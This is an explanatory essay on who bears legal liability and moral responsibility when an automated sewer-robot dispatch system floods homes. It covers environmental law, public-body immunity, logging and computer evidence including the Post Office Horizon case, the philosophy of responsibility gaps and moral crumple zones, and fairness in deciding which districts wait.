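The US Clean Water Act prohibits discharging pollutants into protected waters except as a permit allows. Civil liability does not depend on fault, and the maximum penalty is more than $68,000 a day for each violation. Cities count as "persons" under the Act, so a public utility can be liable. The Act protects only "waters of the United States", which usually include a permanent stream connected to a river but might not include a channel that flows only after rain.

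Residents can sue to enforce the Act, but not over a violation that is wholly in the past. So a single flood that the utility had cleaned up would probably not qualify, but repeated spills might. Any civil penalties would go to the government, not to the residents.

Criminal liability depends on fault, but ordinary negligence can be enough. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor after a contractor's excavator struck an oil pipeline beside an Alaskan river. Hanousek was off duty at home at the time, but prosecutors argued that he had failed to make sure the pipeline was protected during the work. A manager who switched on unapproved dispatch without basic precautions could face a similar argument, even if the manager was off duty when the robot jammed.

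### When public bodies are immune

American householders may find it much harder to get compensation than the government does to punish the spill. Cities or other public bodies run many sewers, and state laws often protect them from lawsuits. The result depends heavily on the state:

| State | What householders would have to show | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | A defect in the sewer system was a substantial cause, and the public body knew or should have known about it and failed to act in time | The flood may be the first sign of the software's fault |
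| California | The damage came from an inherent risk of how the public body deliberately designed, built or maintained the sewer | A home without a required backflow valve may lose |
| Texas | An employee's negligence caused the damage through the use of motor-driven equipment | No employee was operating the robot |

California's Supreme Court applied its test in *City of Oroville v. Superior Court* (2019), after sewage backed up into a dental office. The dentists lost, partly because they had not installed a legally required valve that would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. The twelve householders could argue that jams were an inherent risk of the maintenance plan, since the utility knew the chance that a robot would jam on each trip and accepted it.

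Under the Texas rule, removing a person could also remove a route to compensation. The law may allow a claim if an employee carelessly drives a robot into a narrow pipe, but if software sends the robot, the householders would have to find negligence by the employees who set up or supervised the system, and then connect it to the robot's use. A state could prevent this gap by treating an automated decision as if an employee had made it.

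Householders could also sue a private supplier under state product liability law, although courts disagree about when software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and allow such claims nationally, but it is not law. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by certain AI systems, but it does not give flooded householders a new right to compensation.

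### What the logs must show

In all these legal systems, the result could depend on what the computer recorded. A log that says only "robot sent at 02.04" would show that the utility dispatched it, but not why. These records would answer the main questions in the flood case:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Was the sewer already blocked? | Raw level readings from before and during the trip, and the sensor's last calibration |
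| Why did the software send the robot? | The software version, the map entry, and the probabilities and costs it used |
| Did the utility set sensible limits? | Test results, earlier jams, and the name of anyone who changed a limit |
| Could someone have prevented the flood? | The times of the jam, each warning, each reply and the crew's arrival |
| Has anyone altered the records? | A protected copy that the dispatch team and supplier can't edit |

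The utility should also keep the exact version of the software, so that an independent expert can rerun the decision with the correct pipe width. If the software then keeps the robot in the depot, the error probably came from the map. If it still sends the robot out, the software probably ignored the width. The robot should upload its records whenever it has a connection, because otherwise the only copy might be inside a machine that nobody can recover.

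Deleting the records too early could make a claim impossible to resolve. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will generally have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires some records of safety decisions to be kept for one year and of safety software versions for five. But people in England usually have six years to sue over damaged property, and claims under the new EU directive can arise up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 for some injuries that appear slowly. A utility should therefore base its retention period on the longest time limit likely to apply to a claim.

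Logs can also be wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a fault in the English courts' computer system that caused evidence to go missing, be overwritten or appear lost. A utility should check its logs against evidence from outside the system, such as the crew's photographs and householders' phone calls.

### Does a court assume that the computer was right?

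English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. If someone does, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it was working. Between 1984 and 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act instead required proof that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. Parliament repealed section 69 on the Law Commission's advice, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

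The Post Office scandal discredited the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted hundreds of people who ran branches. The High Court exposed the software's faults in 2019, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

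The danger also arises in civil cases. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, defended a civil claim over a shortfall of about £25,000 without a lawyer. He lost and was left owing about £321,000 in legal costs. A householder who disputed a utility's log would face a similar imbalance, because the utility and its supplier would hold the software, the test results and most of the expertise. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the evidence needed to challenge a computer is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

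Abolishing the presumption might not correct this imbalance. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Courts may have trusted the computer, or the witnesses who vouched for it. Under almost any rule of evidence, the accused would still have needed the system's records and an expert who could interpret them.

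The same article describes an amendment that James Arbuthnot, a member of the House of Lords, proposed in 2024. The amendment listed what a court could consider when deciding whether a system was reliable, including its security, how its operator corrected errors and how often an independent body audited it. It did not become law, but the list is a useful guide to the records a utility should keep.

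Members of the Lords tried again in March 2026 with an amendment that would have removed the presumption and made courts consider whether computer evidence was reliable when someone could reasonably challenge it. They withdrew it after the minister indicated a preference for changing the court rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Arbuthnot told the House that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that both countries' criminal courts still functioned.

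The presumption still appears to be in force. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from computers, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect in October, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot had also asked the minister to deal with civil cases, which the criminal rules would not cover.

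The government's 2025 review proposed to reform the rules for evidence that software generates, such as an accounting system's totals, but not for evidence that a device merely records, such as a photograph. A dispatch log could contain both kinds. An estimate that a sewer had an 8.3 percent chance of being blocked would probably count as generated. The level reading behind it might count as recorded, although a false reading could do as much damage as a wrong estimate.

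The presumption could help either side in the flood case. A prosecutor could use the utility's own log to prove when the robot entered the pipe, and the utility would be well placed to challenge any mistake. But if the log wrongly showed that the sewer was already blocked, the householders would have to find evidence that it was wrong, such as a neighbour's video of water draining normally a few minutes earlier.

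The presumption also supports, at most, the claim that the computer did what its makers designed it to do. It does not show that the map was right, that the sensor was measuring the real water level, or that sending the robot was reasonable. At Taum Sauk, for example, the controller was working correctly while the reservoir overflowed.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes three years of work on whether existing US federal rules could ensure that AI evidence was reliable. The committee's proposed Rule 707, which was out for public comment in December 2025, would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to certain machine outputs presented without an expert. A utility that wanted to use its software's blockage estimate in court would then have to show that the estimate came from sufficient data and a reliable method, properly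 applied to that sewer.

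## Does removing people from the decision leave nobody responsible?

A court can make a utility pay for twelve flooded homes without finding that anyone did wrong. The householders may still want to know who was to blame, why the robot came down their street, and who will stop it happening again. People can usually be fairly blamed for a dispatch system's decisions, because they choose the software, set the costs it uses and decide to leave it running. Some philosophers argue instead that nobody can fairly take the blame when a learning machine makes the decision. A more likely problem is that many people share these choices and each can blame another, or that the public blames a control-room worker who could not have prevented the flood.

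### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the best-known version of the argument. It has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it while it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for it when it doesn't.
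3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast, has better information than a person, or would cost too much to watch.

If all four are true, nobody has enough control to be responsible for what the machine does. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its camera which ground is easy to cross, and drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing.

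A utility can estimate how many jams to expect in a year, even though nobody could have predicted that the robot would jam on that particular night. If each trip has a 1 percent chance of a jam, as in the earlier example, a utility that makes 7,300 trips a year should expect about 73 jams. Matthias anticipates this objection and answers that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That may excuse the employee on duty, but it does not excuse the executive who approved a year of trips, because anyone who had done the arithmetic would have expected dozens of jams.

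The software doesn't have to keep learning in service. The Breda agents learned in a simulation, and a utility could freeze a policy trained this way and test it before using it. A frozen neural network would still be hard to inspect, so it could behave in ways people didn't expect. But if the supplier retrains it every three months, somebody at the utility decides whether to install each new version.

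Supervision also takes less time than in Matthias's examples, which include a nuclear power plant and a group of 16 lifts. At two minutes each, approving 20 dispatches takes 40 minutes a day. Approving 600 would take 20 hours, which could be a real obstacle, but the utility would have chosen to work on that scale.

A utility can also switch the system off before the next trip. A manager who leaves it running after three similar jams has made a decision, even if the software chooses the next pipe. Utilities have managed without automatic dispatch so far, although Matthias argues that society can't do without learning machines.

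A flood could still happen with nobody to blame, if the utility had tested the system carefully and the cause was a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. This can also happen without AI. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely driven vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, where nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

### Dogs, owners and neighbours

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that technology creates no gap in responsibility, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of machine. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, describe one of his examples, a dog that bites. The owner can't predict the bite or inspect the dog's reasons, and the dog isn't morally responsible, yet people hold the owner to account. The same reasoning applies to a utility, which chose an unpredictable system,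 knew roughly how often it would fail and could have restrained it.

Responsibility can also mean having to give reasons. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) describes this as explaining why one took one action rather than another. He suggests designing some devices to answer such questions, though he has personal assistants in mind. A dispatch system could report that it sent the robot because it estimated an 8.3 percent chance of a blockage and a £20,000 loss. It could not explain why £20,000 was the right figure, so someone at the utility would have to.

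Vallor and Vierkant agree that lack of knowledge and control is not the main difficulty, since people often misunderstand their own motives and others still hold them responsible. They object that blame improves behaviour only when the people blamed are vulnerable to those they have harmed. A dog's owner may have to face the bitten neighbour every morning, but the analyst who set the cost of a flood may work for a supplier in another country and never hear about the twelve homes. This is a good reason to doubt that existing habits of blame will be enough, even if Tigard is right that somebody is responsible.

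### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has confused several problems. They distinguish four, which would look something like this at a utility:

| Gap | Example at a utility | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves the blame | The map team, the supplier and the robot's maker each made a small mistake | Give one person the duty to check how the parts work together |
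| Moral accountability: people can't explain their own part | A dispatcher can't tell a colleague why the robot went | Train staff and show them the reasons for each decision |
| Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation | The utility refers a resident to the supplier, which calls the software confidential | Require the utility to answer, and write this into the contract |
| Active responsibility: people don't see preventing harm as their job | Engineers improve the software's accuracy and never ask who gets flooded | Make preventing floods part of their job |

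A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Even a perfect explanation of the software's decisions does not give anyone a duty to act on it. Automatic compensation would help the householders, but a rich company might pay it and carry on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before machine learning. The split between departments before the Merrimack Valley explosions is an example.

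### Control without a person in the loop

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that adding a human approver isn't enough to keep someone responsible, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little real control. They also argue that a system can be under human control even when nobody approves its individual decisions. They set two necessary conditions for human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

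Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons and the facts that matter. Engineers can test this by changing one of them and checking whether the system's behaviour changes too. In one example, software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs was detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. For a dispatch system, engineers could take an alarm from an ordinary street and add a hospital to the map. If the robot's place in the queue stays the same, the software isn't tracking a reason that most people would consider important.

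Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them answerable for it. In the flood case, the supplier's engineers might know that the software uses the map without checking it, but assume that the utility checks its maps. The utility's director might accept responsibility for every trip, but believe that the software checks the maps. Neither would then meet both requirements, and the robot would enter the narrow pipe because nobody had checked the map.

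These tests are more useful than asking whether a human is in the loop, because a utility can apply them before anyone gets hurt. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't settle whose reasons the system should track, and they accept that a system under full human control can still serve a bad purpose. For example, a utility could pass both tests while deliberately leaving its poorest district until last.

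### Why the nearest worker gets the blame

Suppose a utility asks one control-room worker to monitor 300 automatic dispatch orders during an eight-hour shift. Each order takes effect after 15 minutes unless the worker stops it. A new order arrives every 96 seconds, but checking one takes two minutes, so the worker can't check them all. About nine are waiting at any time. If 1 order in 100 is wrong, three wrong orders will appear in a shift. After a flood, the log will show that the worker had 15 minutes to stop the robot and didn't stop it.

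Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people in this position can take the blame for a whole system. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also put up with a filter that kept clogging instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

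In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose instead of lowering it, and the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

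The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced. She gives a counterexample in which the blame went to the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the accidents became widely known.

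The control-room worker is closer to the pilots, because the screen did show the order. The earlier evidence on supervisors suggests that many people would miss it. Adding a supervisor could make the utility look more responsible while mainly giving the public someone to blame. The utility could avoid this by limiting orders to the number a person can check, and by stating in writing that the manager who set the workload is responsible for any orders beyond that number.

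### A named executive and a record of choices

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. By the same reasoning, a named executive at the utility could sign a statement accepting the risk before each increase in the system's autonomy. The executive would need to understand the test results and have the authority to stop the system and fund repairs. If a junior engineer signed instead, they would become another crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

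British banks offer a precedent. Since 2016, regulators have required them to name a senior manager responsible for each main area of the business, an idea a parliamentary commission proposed in 2013. It is hard to tell how much this has improved banks' behaviour, because other banking rules changed in the same years. No water utility appears to have tested this approach for automatic dispatch.

The executive's signature would mean little if nobody knew who had chosen the costs and thresholds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how computer systems shift discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts. They note that in some US states, private contractors could not or would not explain mistakes in systems that allocated welfare benefits. A utility could record who set each cost and threshold, why, and what would happen with a different figure. In the earlier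 river example, the record would show who left out the harm to the river and that including it would send the robot out.

At Taum Sauk, staff emails helped investigators reconstruct such choices, but writing the reasons down did not prevent the overflow. A record is more likely to prevent harm if someone outside the team reviews it before the system starts.

### Who should investigate?

Elish's cases support holding an independent inquiry before anyone assigns blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

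Even an independent investigation can give an unbalanced account. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found problems throughout the organisation but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". An investigator therefore needs to examine design, staffing and managers' decisions as closely as the actions of the last person to touch the controls.

Britain's railways have had a separate investigator since 2005, as the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash recommended. It looks for causes and does not prosecute. The Environment Agency investigates sewage pollution in England but also prosecutes it, which gives employees a reason to say as little as possible. A separate body for serious sewer failures could get franker answers, although it would be expensive if it had to investigate every minor fault, such as a jammed robot.

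### Who may decide which districts wait?

Even a system that works perfectly has to put some streets last. Suppose alarms arrive from two districts at once and only one robot is free. It clears 80 percent of blockages in time. These figures are invented:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is real | 6% | 10% |
| Damage if a home floods | £40,000 | £15,000 |
| Expected benefit, using actual damage | £1,920 | £1,200 |
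| Expected benefit, counting every home as £20,000 | £960 | £1,600 |

If the software counts actual damage, it sends the robot to District A, where the homes contain more expensive things. If it counts every home equally, it sends the robot to District B, which is poorer and more likely to flood. Choosing to count actual damage is therefore enough to neglect the poorer district, even if nobody intends to. The damage figure also leaves out how hard it is for a family without insurance to find £15,000.

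Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by the philosophers Simpson and Müller that society should reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person. A utility could apply both ideas by ranking alarms by expected damage but responding to each within 24 hours. If this rule required sending the robot to District B first, and District A's sewer then got no help in time, the utility would give up £720 of expected benefit.

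Engineers can calculate the £720, but they have no special authority to decide whether fairness is worth that much, and the supplier has even less. A private utility's executives shouldn't decide alone either, because households in England can't switch to another sewerage company if they disagree. The regulator could approve the rule after consulting residents, and the named executive would then answer for applying it. Flint's decision to dig everywhere also made some people wait longer, but it came from an elected mayor, so voters knew who had made it.

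Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that morality sometimes forces people into tragic choices, and that the responsibility gap created by leaving such choices to machines can be welcome. A duty manager with one robot and two flooding streets might well be glad not to choose. But the software would only be applying priorities that people had set earlier, and hiding this would leave residents with nobody to argue with.

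### Challenging the neglect of a street

Residents can see when a robot jams, but nobody tells them when the software decides not to send one. To let residents challenge these decisions, the utility could publish each district's average wait after an alarm and the date of its last inspections. A resident who thought a street was being neglected could then ask why, and someone outside the dispatch team would have to reply.

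The reviewer should also be able to order an inspection. A district that gets few inspections will have few recorded defects, so residents can't prove neglect from the utility's own records. Fifty inspections a year would cost about £40,000 at £800 each and provide information about pipes that the software had not been selecting for inspection.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call for better public accountability but don't propose this right, and no utility appears to have tried it with automatic dispatch. Flint offers some evidence that outside pressure can change priorities, since the settlement that prioritized the pipes most likely to be lead followed a lawsuit. Residents of most streets couldn't afford to sue. Even a free review would probably be used mostly by residents with the time and confidence to complain, so the utility would still need random inspections in districts where nobody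 requests one.
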